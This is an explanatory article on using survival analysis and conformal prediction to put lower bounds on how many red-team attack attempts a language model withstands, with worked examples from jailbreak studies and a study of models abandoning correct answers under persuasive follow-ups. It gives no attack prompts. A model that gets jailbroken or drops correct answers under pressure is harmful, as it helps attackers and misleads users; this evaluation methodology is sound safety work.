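# Conformal lower bounds on time to failure from red-team runs that stop early

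## Red-team logs as survival data

A conformal lower bound on time to failure is the number of attack attempts that an AI model will withstand without misbehaving, with a stated probability such as 90%. Evaluators compute it from logs of earlier attacks. "Conformal" refers to conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn past observations into a guarantee about the next one without assuming a particular probability distribution. Many of the logs are incomplete because testers run out of money or patience before the model fails, so nobody learns how many more attempts it would have withstood. Clinical trials leave the same gap when they end while some patients are still alive. Survival analysis, the field of medical statistics that deals with such data, supplies most of the vocabulary.

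### Runs, failures and success rates

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before malicious users do. In a *run*, one attacker (a person or a program) pursues one goal against one model, and a log records every attempt. The goal might be a working phishing site or a recipe that the model should refuse to give. The run ends when the model fails or the attacker stops.

A *judge*, a person or program that reads a response and returns yes or no, decides what counts as a failure, and the criteria differ a lot between studies. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents with automated attackers and counted a jailbreak (an attack that gets past a model's safeguards) only once a judge had marked every phase of a harmful plan as complete. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, looked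 for "universal" jailbreaks, which had to work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking.

Judges also make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. A false alarm ends the run too early, while a missed failure makes the recorded time too long. When Talokar and colleagues had people check the judge that marked phases as complete, 99% of the completions it had declared were real, and it had caught 94% of the real ones. Even with a judge this accurate, "time to failure" strictly means time to the first response that the judge flags.

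The usual summary of a batch of runs is the attack success rate, the share of goals that the attacker reached. It leaves out how many tries the attacker had. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and its rival 31%, because the first had 392 tries at each goal and the second had a single scored response. An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues add that analysts often cannot correct such a mismatch afterwards without very detailed logs.

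Two models can also have the same attack success rate even though one takes far more effort to break. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs experts to break safeguards, and its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The attacks the experts eventually found worked about equally well on both, but one model took roughly 40 times as much expert effort. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives the change as "minutes to several hours".

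Time to failure, like the success rate, depends on more than the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured failure rate also depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Timm and colleagues used the same judge to score randomly assembled and expert-steered attacks on Grok 4.5. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 steered by experts.

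### A log of eight runs

This example uses a made-up log of eight runs against one model. The evaluator gave half of the runs a limit of 10 attempts and the other half a limit of 30, choosing at random within each type of goal. The T column shows the true time to failure, which a real evaluator would not know for the runs that stopped early.

| Run | Type of goal (X) | Stopping point (C) | Time to failure (T) | Logged time | How the run ended |
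|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | general | 30 | 2 | 2 | model failed |
| 2 | general | 10 | 4 | 4 | model failed |
| 3 | biology | 30 | 7 | 7 | model failed |
| 4 | general | 10 | 9 | 9 | model failed |
| 5 | biology | 10 | 14 (hidden) | 10 | attacker stopped |
| 6 | general | 30 | 17 | 17 | model failed |
| 7 | biology | 10 | 35 (hidden) | 10 | attacker stopped |
| 8 | biology | 30 | 45 (hidden) | 30 | attacker stopped |

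*Time to failure*, T, is the number of attempts until the model would first fail if the run went on long enough. It could also be measured in hours or conversational turns. The *stopping point*, C, is where the run would end if the model had not failed. When the protocol fixes C, as in this log, it is called a *cap*. The evaluator sees only the *logged time*, min(T, C), and whether T or C came first.

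Runs 5, 7 and 8 are *right-censored*, meaning the evaluator knows only that T is greater than C. Published results sometimes have this form. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI could give only a lower limit on the cost of finding one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that limit at $14,000, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. How much an evaluator can learn from a run without failures depends on how rare failures are. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts without a harmful response shift the odds between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000 by a factor of only 0.77.

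The *features*, X, are whatever the evaluator knows about a run before it begins. Here X is the type of goal, but in other settings it could be the attacker's experience or the language of the attack. Features can greatly affect the time to failure. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's site, says that the latest models from some providers take about 30 minutes to break and those from others about five hours, while requests that companies have worked less on blocking take about 10 minutes.

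According to the T column, the model survives more than 20 attempts in runs 7 and 8, which is 2 of the 8 runs, or 25%. Without that column, the evaluator has to decide how to treat the three unfinished runs, and the easy options all give wrong estimates.

Dropping the three unfinished runs leaves five, all of which failed by attempt 17, so the estimate is zero. The average time to failure also falls, from 16.6 attempts to 7.8. The model looks much weaker than it is because the unfinished runs tend to be the ones in which it lasted longest. Treating the three as full-length survivals, on the grounds that nobody broke the model, gives 3 in 8, or 37.5%. This error is the dangerous one because it overstates the model's resistance. Run 5, for example, stopped after ten attempts and would have failed at the fourteenth. Counting every stop as a failure gives 1 in 8, which is too low but errs on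 the side of caution. The *naive bound* rests on this idea and is safe but often needlessly low.

Statisticians get round the problem by asking a smaller question at each attempt. The *survival function*, S(t) = P(T > t), is the chance that the model withstands more than t attempts. The *hazard*, h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t), is the chance that it fails at attempt t given that it has withstood all the earlier ones. A model that survives t attempts has got past each hazard in turn, so

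S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

If the hazard is the same p at every attempt, the probability of surviving t attempts is (1 − p)^t, the formula behind the 98% for 392 tries. Estimating the hazard at each attempt requires only the runs still going at that point, so a run that stopped at attempt 10 can count towards the first ten hazards and then leave the calculation.

In the toy log, eight runs are still active at the first failure, seven at the second, six at the third and five at the fourth, so these failures reduce S to 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 1/2. After attempt 10 only runs 6 and 8 remain, and one of them fails at attempt 17, which halves S again. The estimate for 20 attempts is therefore 25%, which matches the true figure. This method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, introduced in 1958.

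Eight real runs are unlikely to give an exact match. The method works because the longer cap was assigned at random among runs 5 to 8, so runs 6 and 8 could stand in for runs 5 and 7 after attempt 10. If the evaluator had instead stopped the runs that looked hopeless for the attacker, the two that continued would have been a poor guide to how the stopped runs would have gone.

### Split conformal prediction

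A survival curve describes a population of runs, and it is only an estimate, which can be inaccurate when the log is small. An evaluator who wants a guarantee about the next run can get one from a method based on ranks.

Suppose for now that no runs are censored, and that nine earlier runs continued until the model failed, at attempts 3, 5, 8, 11, 12, 19, 26, 40 and 75. Suppose also that these nine and the next run are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely. Runs that the evaluator draws independently from one pool of attackers and goals are exchangeable. The next run then has a one-in-ten chance of being the lowest of the ten, so its time to failure will be 3 or more with probability 90%. For an 80% lower bound, the evaluator can use the second-lowest value, 5, because the next run falls below 5 only if it is one of the two lowest.

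With n earlier runs and a tolerated error rate α, the bound is the k-th smallest time, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Ties can only make the bound more conservative. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so the hazard may be flat, rise or vary irregularly, but a useful bound requires enough runs. With eight runs and α = 0.1, k rounds down to zero, and the only 90% bound is the trivial one of a single attempt, which every run reaches.

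A bound that varies with the features also requires a method for predicting T from X. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) describes the procedure, which is called *split conformal prediction*. The evaluator divides the log into a training set and a *calibration set*, fits any prediction method on the training set, and uses the calibration set to measure how wrong the predictions are. Suppose the calibration set has nine runs and the largest overshoot among them is 7 attempts, meaning that the model failed 7 attempts sooner than predicted. By the same ranking argument, the next run's overshoot will be 7 or less with probability at least 90%. If the prediction is 12 attempts for a general goal and 40 for a biology goal, the bounds are 5 and 33. A bad prediction method produces large overshoots, which make the bounds too low to be useful, but each bound still holds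 with probability at least 90%.

A number L(X) of this kind is a *lower predictive bound*, or LPB. Its *coverage* is the probability that the time to failure is at least the bound, and the target is

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

with α = 0.1 for a 90% bound.

That probability is an average over future runs, and people easily misread it. Suppose half of the future runs pursue general goals and half pursue biology goals. If the bound holds for 98% of the general runs and 82% of the biology runs, its average coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. But it is wrong for 18% of the biology runs, the ones that worry people most, which is nearly twice the 10% error rate a reader would expect.

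As Candès and colleagues define it, the probability also averages over which runs happened to end up in the log. The nine-run bound, which is the smallest of the nine times, has true coverage below 80% whenever all nine runs outlast the shortest fifth of all runs. This has probability 0.8^9, about 13%, so roughly one log in seven or eight yields a "90%" bound that covers less than 80% of future runs. A larger calibration set reduces this second problem but not the gap between biology and general goals.

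### Why the stopping point matters

The ranking argument used T for every calibration run, but a red-team log does not contain T for every run. How much of the argument an evaluator can still use depends partly on whether the log contains C for the runs in which the model failed.

The toy log records C for every run, including those that failed early. Run 3 failed at attempt 7, but the log shows that the protocol had allowed it 30. Candès and colleagues call this *Type I censoring*: the evaluator knows C for every run, but T only for the runs that failed in time. If a human attacker without a fixed limit succeeds at attempt 7, C is unknown, because she might otherwise have given up at attempt 8 or carried on all week. Logs of such runs fall under *general right-censoring*. The evaluator has the features, the logged time and the outcome, but knows C only for the runs that ended without a failure,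 and so cannot, for instance, pick out all the runs that would have been allowed to last at least 20 attempts.

Either way, the reasons for stopping have to be harmless in a particular sense. The standard condition is *conditionally independent censoring*: among runs with the same features X, the stopping point carries no information about the time to failure. In symbols,

T ⊥ C | X,

where ⊥ stands for "is independent of" and the bar for "given". Written out, P(T > t, C > c | X) = P(T > t | X) × P(C > c | X) for every t and c.

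The condition allows C to depend on X. An evaluator who expects biology goals to be harder may allow them 50 attempts and general goals 10. If the log omits the type of goal, a higher cap becomes a sign of a longer time to failure, and the condition fails. Recording the type makes the condition hold, because all runs of the same type have the same cap. Candès and colleagues also consider a stronger condition, *completely independent censoring*, or (T, X) ⊥ C, under which C cannot depend on the features either. Using a single cap for every run satisfies it.

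Conditional independence fails when something that X does not capture influences both T and C. For example, an attacker may give up because the model seems unbreakable. A program can also cause this problem if it adjusts its budget based on the responses it gets. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) concerns a simpler kind of run, in which a program samples responses to one prompt until an unsafe one appears. Its method gives each prompt its own cap and does not allow the cap to change in response to the outputs, because that would make C depend on T.

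### Survival analysis of language models so far

Researchers already apply these methods to language models, though mostly to describe them rather than to derive bounds. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, analysed 36,951 conversational turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each conversation began with one of 700 academic questions, and Li and colleagues kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. The model then received up to eight follow-up messages meant to change its answer, using tactics such as appeals to experts, emotional pleading and false agreement. T was the first round in which the answer no longer agreed with the original one. Conversations still consistent after round eight were right-censored. Abandoning a correct answer to an academic question is a milder failure than a jailbreak, but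 both can be recorded as times to failure, right-censored when the conversation ends first.

The features included the model's identity, the subject and difficulty of the question, and *semantic drift*, a measure of how far each message moves in meaning from the one before. Li and colleagues fitted three families of survival model. A Cox model multiplies a shared baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the features. An accelerated failure time model stretches or compresses the time scale. A random survival forest averages many decision trees and assumes little about the shape of the curve.

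All the models were about equally good at ranking which conversations would fail first, scoring between 0.845 and 0.874 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Cox models predicted survival probabilities less accurately, with an average squared error of about 0.34, compared with 0.18 for the accelerated failure time models. A likely reason is that this kind of Cox model assumes a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every round, and tests by Li and colleagues showed clear departures from that assumption for sudden drift.

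Sudden drift was the main warning sign, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Accumulated drift appeared protective, with time to failure 1.4 to 2.6 times longer depending on the model. But this effect may not be real, because accumulated drift can only grow as a conversation goes on, so conversations that last longer for any reason will tend to have more of it. Li and colleagues also report that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift survived a median of 4.2 rounds, against 7.8 or more for the low-risk group, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

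They also turned one of the models into an alarm that goes off when the predicted chance of failure within the next two rounds gets too high. Of 140 test conversations, 88 failed, and the alarm went off before the failure in 76% of those, with a median lead of two rounds. It also went off in 19% of the 52 conversations that reached the end without failing.

Two later studies have much the same design. Talokar and colleagues allowed their attackers up to ten strategies per prompt and treated an agent still unbroken after ten as right-censored at that point. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 episodes in which an agent could take a small reward at once or hold out for a larger one over 20 steps. In more than four in five episodes, the agent was still holding out at the end.

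Within each of these studies, every run had the same cap. Conditionally independent censoring therefore holds automatically, because a constant is independent of every variable, but the data contain no information about what happens after round 8, strategy 10 or step 20. The survival probabilities from the best models of Li and colleagues depend on an assumed distribution for T and have no coverage guarantee.

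## Calibrating a bound when every stopping point is known

The naive bound comes from applying the ranking rule for uncensored runs to the logged times. It is valid whatever made the runs stop, and the proof takes one line. The logged time min(T, C) never exceeds T, so

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ P(min(T, C) ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The right-hand inequality is the standard conformal guarantee. It requires only that the logged runs and the next one be exchangeable, so T and C can depend on each other in any way. If every attacker gave up one attempt before the model would have failed, the bound would still hold, though it would be lower than necessary.

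### A naive bound worked by hand

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, attacked three small open models with 60 prompts each. The prompts came in equal numbers from the misinformation, illegal activities and general harm categories of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Topol repeated each prompt word for word until the model failed or had withstood ten attempts. A judge model counted a response as a failure if it contained specific steps towards the harmful goal, even when the attacked model had refused the goal itself. The judge's labels differed from human labels on 17.1% of 749 responses, so the bounds below are rough even as measurements of harm.

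With n = 60 and α = 0.1, α(n + 1) is 6.1, which rounds down to 6. The 90% bound is therefore the sixth-smallest logged time.

| Model | Failures in 60 runs | 90% naive bound (attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 10 (the cap) |

Llama 3.2 failed on five prompts within the first five attempts and on a sixth at attempt 7. Qwen 3 failed only four times, so its sixth-smallest logged time comes from a run that reached the cap, and its bound equals the cap. Qwen 3's true 10% point could be 11 attempts or 11,000. Phi-3 Mini gets the trivial bound because at least half of its 16 failures on misinformation prompts came at the first attempt.

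The gap between 7 and 10 is weak evidence that Qwen 3 is the tougher model. It is based on two failures, and Topol found no significant difference between the two survival curves (p = 0.48).

Topol calls the censoring in this log "informative" because a model that resists all ten attempts has given evidence of robustness. That is right in the everyday sense, since an unbroken run shows that T is greater than 10. In survival analysis, though, stopping is informative if the stopping point still depends on T after the analyst has accounted for the recorded information. Here, as in the other studies with a single cap, C was the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about T. The evidence of robustness comes from the outcome of the run. Topol's limitations section uses the technical sense. It assumes non-informative censoring and warns that the assumption could fail if harder prompts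 had longer attack sequences, which cannot happen when every prompt has the same cap.

### How much the naive bound gives away

A naive bound can be far too low when many runs stop early. Candès and colleagues illustrate this with an exactly solvable case in which T and C are independent and have constant hazards. In terms of attempts, suppose the model lasts 100 attempts on average. The ideal 90% bound, the point that exactly 90% of runs get past, is then about 10.5 attempts. If attackers would also give up after 100 attempts on average, the naive bound settles at 5.3. If they would give up after 11 on average, the naive bound is about 1, and this "90%" bound holds for 99% of runs. In general, if stopping is b times as frequent as failure, the naive bound is the ideal one divided by 1 + b, so there is no limit to how loose it can get.

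The reason is that a naive bound has to leave room for two kinds of early ending. When T and C are independent given X, the ideal naive bound L for a given kind of run satisfies

P(T ≥ L | X) × P(C ≥ L | X) = 1 − α.

If a tenth of the runs stop before attempt 5, L cannot go above 5 even for a model that never fails. But if no run stops before L, the second factor is 1 and early stopping does not lower the bound. This was the case for Llama 3.2, whose unfinished runs all went to attempt 10.

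It would be convenient if the assumption of conditionally independent censoring were enough by itself to justify something better. Theorem 1 of Candès and colleagues rules this out. Take any method whose bound covers T with probability at least 1 − α for every joint distribution of X, C and T that satisfies T ⊥ C | X, where X is continuous and T and C are continuous or discrete. Then, for every such distribution,

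P(min(T, C) ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

So the bound must also be valid for the logged time, and the evaluator could have used the naive approach.

The proof compares two situations that produce identical logs. In the first, the model would have failed at T and the attacker stopped at C. In the second, the model would have failed at exactly min(T, C), so every attacker who stopped did so just as the model was about to fail. Since the logs match, the method returns the same bound in both cases. The guarantee does not directly cover the second case, because T and C are dependent there. Candès and colleagues extend it to that case using a 2020 theorem by Shah and Peters about tests of conditional independence. If X is continuous, a test that raises a false alarm with probability at most α under every conditionally independent distribution also raises an alarm with probability at most α under any other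 distribution. The proof treats the event "the next run failed before its bound" as the alarm. This event has probability at most α whenever T and C are conditionally independent, so the same limit holds in the second case, where the time to failure is the logged time.

The requirement that X be continuous matters in practice because red-team features are often just a few categories. If the type of goal is the only feature, all biology runs have the same X, and under conditionally independent censoring the biology runs with long caps are a representative sample of all biology runs. An evaluator who has enough runs with long caps for each type can calibrate each type separately on those runs, without modelling the stopping. This doesn't work with a continuous feature such as a skill rating, or with dozens of features at once, because hardly any two runs share the same X.

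For richer features, the evaluator needs some knowledge of the stopping mechanism, specifically how likely each kind of run was to continue long enough. Theorem 1 rules out only methods that are valid under every stopping mechanism at once. Medical researchers usually have to estimate the mechanism, although Candès and colleagues point out that this is much easier than estimating survival, since under Type I censoring C is recorded for every patient. An evaluator who wrote the protocol may know the probabilities exactly.

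### Calibrating on the long runs

The method of Candès and colleagues discards the runs with early stopping points and corrects for the resulting bias. As an illustration, a made-up log has 200 calibration runs, half with biology goals and half with general ones. The evaluator randomly capped each run at either 30 or 5 attempts. The probability of getting the 30-attempt cap was 0.8 for a biology run and 0.2 for a general run. In this example, the draw matched those probabilities exactly, so 80 biology runs and 20 general runs got 30 attempts.

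The evaluator first fixes a *cutoff*, c0, and keeps only the runs with C ≥ c0. With c0 = 30, that leaves 80 biology runs and 20 general ones. The filter depends on C, not T. A run in which the model failed at attempt 3 is kept if its cap was 30 and dropped if its cap was 5, so the evaluator must know the stopping point even for runs that ended in failure.

Next, the evaluator replaces T with min(T, c0). This value is known for every remaining run, because the model either failed within 30 attempts or survived all 30. The truncation would matter more if some caps were longer than the cutoff. A logged time of 45 is possible with a cap of 50 but not with a cap of 30, so untruncated logged times would depend on C even if T did not.

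The remaining runs are still unrepresentative, since four in five have biology goals, compared with half of the original log. Writing P for the distribution of whatever stands in the brackets, the remaining runs follow

P(X | C ≥ c0) × P(min(T, C, c0) | X, C ≥ c0)

= P(X | C ≥ c0) × P(min(T, c0) | X, C ≥ c0) (arithmetic: C is at least c0)

= P(X | C ≥ c0) × P(min(T, c0) | X) (**conditionally independent censoring**)

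The last line is the only place where independence enters. The distribution that the evaluator wants is P(X) × P(min(T, c0) | X), so once the last line holds, only the mix of features is wrong. Statisticians call this a *covariate shift*, and weights can correct it. By Bayes' rule the right weight for a run with features x is

w(x) = P(C ≥ c0) / P(C ≥ c0 | X = x).

The numerator is the same for all runs and cancels, so the evaluator uses the *inverse-censoring weight*, 1 / P(C ≥ c0 | X = x). This weight is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a biology run and 1/0.2 = 5 for a general one. The 80 biology runs then have a total weight of 100, and so do the 20 general runs, which restores the original balance.

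The last step is to calibrate the bound, using the total weight of the runs where the ordinary procedure uses the number of runs. Suppose these are the ten earliest failures among the remaining runs.

| Failed at attempt | Type of goal | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | general | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | biology | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 6 | general | 5 | 11.25 |
| 7 | biology | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 8 | general | 5 | 17.5 |
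| 9 | general | 5 | 22.5 |
| 12 | biology | 1.25 | 23.75 |
| 13 | general | 5 | 28.75 |
| 15 | biology | 1.25 | 30 |
| 16 | general | 5 | 35 |

The next run's time to failure is unknown, so the procedure counts its weight as if the run failed at once. For a general goal, the total weight is 205 and the 10% allowance is 20.5. The next run uses 5 of that, leaving 15.5. The running total passes 15.5 at attempt 8, so the bound is 8. For a biology goal, the same arithmetic leaves 18.875, and the bound is 9.

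Without weights, the evaluator would take the tenth-smallest of the 100 remaining times and report a bound of 16. In the weighted log, about 15% of runs (30 out of 200) fail before that, so the nominal 90% bound would hold for only 85%. The bound is too high, making the model look safer than it is, because the filter favoured the goals on which the model lasts longer. The naive bound on all 200 runs could not be higher than 5, since half of them had ended by then.

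The bounds of 8 and 9 barely distinguish the two types of goal, because this simple version uses no predictions. To get bounds that do, the evaluator uses the training set to estimate q(x), the number of attempts before which the model fails with probability α in a run with features x. The overshoot for each calibration run is q(X) − min(T, c0), and the bound for a new run is q(x) minus the weighted (1 − α) quantile of the overshoots, or c0 if c0 is smaller. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* proposes treating a low bound of this kind as a sign that a prompt is high-risk and needs stronger safety checks.

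If the weights are exact, coverage is at least 1 − α for a log of any size. If C does not depend on the features, every weight is 1 and the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction on the long runs. If the evaluator estimates the weights and rescales them to average 1, coverage can fall below 1 − α by at most half their average error. An average error of 0.1 therefore lowers coverage by at most five percentage points. Accurate predictions of T can also make up for poor weights, a property known as double robustness.

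Candès and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated datasets in each of four settings, with a target coverage of 90%. Six standard survival methods, including the Cox model, fell short of the target in most cases. The naive bounds had coverage far above 90% and were close to zero. The weighted bounds had coverage near 90% and were fairly close to the ideal values.

### Where to put the cutoff

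No bound from this method can exceed the cutoff c0, because the calibration data contain no information about what happens after it. If fewer than about 10% of runs fail before c0, the 90% bound is c0. Candès and colleagues encountered this limit with records of 14,861 people who had tested positive for COVID-19, of whom 484 died. They set the cutoff at 14 days and the target at 99%. In tests that combined the real patient features with partly simulated times, the lower-risk patients all received a bound of exactly 14 days. A bound equal to the cutoff should be read as "14 or more" here, and as "10 or more" for Qwen 3.

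A ceiling is less of a problem for a lower bound than for an upper one. Mao (2026), in *Conformal prediction for censored life history data*, notes that most conformal work on censored survival times has dealt with lower bounds, because an informative upper bound requires follow-up far into the upper tail. In red-teaming, that would mean continuing until nearly every run had ended in failure.

A higher cutoff raises the ceiling but leaves fewer runs, with more uneven weights. In the example above, the 100 long runs are equivalent to only about 64 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights). If some kind of run has no chance of reaching the cutoff, its weight is infinite and the method can give no useful bound for it. The *positivity* condition rules this out by requiring every kind of run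 to have some chance of reaching the cutoff. Researchers who study cause and effect have to assume a similar condition, but here, as Candès and colleagues point out, the analyst can always satisfy it by choosing a lower cutoff.

To choose c0, they hold out a quarter of the training set, try a range of values, and pick the cutoff that gives the highest average bound on the held-out part. They don't use the calibration runs to make this choice. An evaluator who tried several cutoffs on the calibration set and reported the best result would favour cutoffs that did well by chance, although Candès and colleagues prove that coverage can still hold approximately under suitable conditions.

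Sesia and Svetnik (2024), in *Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data*, found that the bounds are sensitive to c0 and become uninformative when it is too small or too large. Their experiments confirmed that a suitable value may not exist.

The filter also discards some information the evaluator has. If a run was capped at 5 attempts and the model failed at attempt 3, the evaluator knows it failed before attempt 30, but the filter still drops the run. It has to, because keeping the short runs that failed while dropping those that did not would over-represent failures in the calibration set. Mao's method can use such runs because it weights each run by one divided by the probability that the run was still under observation when it became clear whether the model failed before attempt 30. For this run, that happened at attempt 3.

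### A separate cutoff for each kind of run

*Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2023) starts from a case where any single cutoff works badly. Half of the units have a late stopping point and half have an early one. A similar red-team log could contain 100 biology runs, half capped at 50 attempts and half at 10, and 100 general runs, all capped at 10. With a cutoff of 10, no biology bound can exceed 10, even though 50 of the biology runs could have lasted much longer. With any higher cutoff, no general runs remain.

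They solve this by letting the cutoff vary with X and tying it to the bound under consideration. To find out whether the model lasted 25 attempts in a given run, an evaluator needs a cap of at least 25, and a cap of 50 is no better.

The training set supplies a whole family of predictions. For each level a between 0 and 1, q_a(x) is the number of attempts before which the model fails with predicted probability a, and each level gives one candidate bound for every kind of run. If the predictions were perfect, a = α would be the right level. Because they are not, the calibration set is used to estimate how often each candidate would be wrong:

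α̂(a) = Σ w_a(X_i) · 1{T_i < q_a(X_i) ≤ C_i} / Σ w_a(X_i) · 1{q_a(X_i) ≤ C_i}.

The sums run over the calibration runs, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The denominator adds up the weights of all runs whose cap was at least as long as their own candidate bound, and the numerator includes only those in which the model failed before that bound. The weight w_a(x) is one divided by P(C ≥ q_a(x) | X = x). Gui and colleagues use independence when they multiply the probability of failing before the candidate bound by the probability of having a long enough cap to get the probability of both.

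Suppose that at some level the candidate bounds are 6 attempts for general goals and 25 for biology goals. All 100 general runs are long enough to use, each with weight 1, and the model failed before attempt 6 in 9 of them. Only the 50 biology runs with the longer cap are usable, each with weight 2, and the model failed before attempt 25 in 4 of them. The estimated error rate is (9 + 2 × 4) / 200, or 8.5%. At the next level up, the candidates are 7 and 30, with 12 and 5 failures, and the estimate is (12 + 2 × 5) / 200, or 11%. The procedure picks the highest level for which the estimate is at most α at that level and at every lower level. Here it returns bounds of 6 and 25.

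*Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) describes a naive version of the same estimate, which counts a run as a miss if either the failure or the stopping point comes before the candidate bound. This version would rule out these candidates, because the 50 biology runs that had to end by attempt 10 would all count as misses and the estimated error rate would be 63 in 200, or 31.5%.

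Very large weights can still make the results erratic, so Gui and colleagues also test a version that limits each candidate bound to a length that a reasonable share of similar runs had the chance to reach. They set that share at 1/log(n), where n is the number of calibration runs. With 1,000 runs the share is about 14%, so no weight is greater than about 7. The bound again has a ceiling, which now varies with the kind of run.

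Their guarantee applies to the log an evaluator actually has, whereas the fixed-cutoff guarantee averages over all the logs the evaluator might have collected. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least 1 − α minus an error term. Such a guarantee is closer to what an evaluator with a single log wants to know, but the error term is large. With 1,000 calibration runs, δ = 0.1 and perfectly known weights all equal to 1, the error term is about 8 percentage points, so a nominal 90% bound has a guaranteed coverage of about 82%. If the weights can go up to 7, the error term is 44 points and the guaranteed coverage falls to about 46%.

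The difference between the two guarantees is clearest in small logs. In Topol's log, Llama 3.2 failed on 6 of 60 prompts, which is exactly 10%, so the adaptive rule would give the cap of 10 as the bound. The naive bound is 7 because it includes an allowance for the next run, which the adaptive estimate lacks. With 60 runs, the error term is 34 points even when all weights are 1. An evaluator with so few runs and a single cap gains nothing from adaptive cutoffs and should report 7.

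The evidence for the method is therefore largely experimental. Gui and colleagues ran six simulations, each with 100 datasets of 1,000 training, 1,000 calibration and 5,000 test points, and aimed for 90% coverage. In the four settings with a single feature, the naive bounds were very conservative. The fixed-cutoff bounds were lower than those from the adaptive method with limited weights, especially in the three settings where the relation between failure and stopping changed sharply across the feature's range. Without the limit on weights, the adaptive bounds varied a lot between datasets in two of those settings. With ten features, both adaptive versions reached the target coverage and were much more stable than the fixed-cutoff method.

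Gui and colleagues plot these gains and do not tabulate the average bounds, but the distributions behind the simulations show how much improvement was possible. In their opening example, at a feature value of 3, the ideal 90% bound is 3.9 time units, while the ideal naive bound is 0.31, less than a twelfth of that. About 27% of units with this feature value have a stopping point of 3.9 or later, which is enough for a weighted method to use.

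The advantage was smaller on real data. Gui and colleagues predicted when users of a mobile app would begin their 14th active day, using three weeks of records in which 19.7% of the times were censored. They calibrated on 500 users at a time and repeated this 50 times. Both adaptive versions had almost exactly 90% coverage, as far as the censored data could show. The fixed cutoff covered slightly more than 90%, with more variation between repeats. Even the naive bound's coverage was only slightly too high, although its average value was lower. Early stopping had little effect on these data because about four in five times were fully observed.

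## Unknown stopping points and the doubly robust property

Fixed and adaptive cutoffs both require the stopping point C of every run, including those in which the model failed. When a protocol sets the stopping points, the evaluator can look them up. Under general right-censoring, as when human attackers work without a fixed limit, the log contains C only for the runs they abandoned.

### Shortcuts that skew the log

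With a cutoff of 20 attempts, the evaluator needs the runs with C ≥ 20. Candès and colleagues warn against using only the ones that are easy to identify, namely those the attacker abandoned at attempt 20 or later. These runs have different times to failure from other runs with the same features, and weights that depend on the features cannot correct the difference. The model survived at least 20 attempts in every one of them, so with enough such runs the evaluator would get a 90% bound of 20 for any model, however weak.

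Another option is to keep only the runs in which the model failed, since T is known for them. As in the toy log, these runs over-represent early failures. Under conditionally independent censoring, this lowers the bound for any one kind of run, which is the safe direction, but the mix of kinds among the kept runs can raise the overall bound. For example, if attackers soon give up on biology goals, few biology runs end in failure, so the evaluator calibrates mostly on general goals, on which the model may last longer.

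When attackers may quit before reaching a run's cap, Candès and colleagues offer a partial solution: count quitting as a failure and correct only for the caps. The evaluator applies the fixed-cutoff method to T′, the earlier of failure and quitting, and uses the cap as the stopping point. Since T′ never exceeds the failure time T, a valid lower bound on T′ is also valid for T. Given the features, the cap must be jointly independent of T and the quitting time, which assigning caps at random ensures. Quitting and failure can depend on each other in any way. The drawback is that early quitting keeps the bound low. If a tenth of the attackers quit before attempt 5, the 90% bound will be about 5 at most.

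### Weighting the runs that ended in failure

Davidov and colleagues reweight the failed runs to correct their mix of features. On the training set, the evaluator fits a failure-time model, which supplies a family of candidate bounds q_a(x), as in the adaptive-cutoff method. The evaluator also trains a classifier to predict the probability that a run with features x will fail. Any ordinary classifier works, because the log records the outcome of every run. The evaluator then weights each failed calibration run by one divided by this probability. The estimated error rate at level a is the weighted share of failed runs in which the failure came before the run's candidate bound, and the procedure picks the highest level at which this estimate is acceptable.

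With exact weights, this estimate can only err on the high side (apart from sampling error), because for every kind of run

P(T < q_a(x) | the run ends in failure, X = x) ≥ P(T < q_a(x) | X = x).

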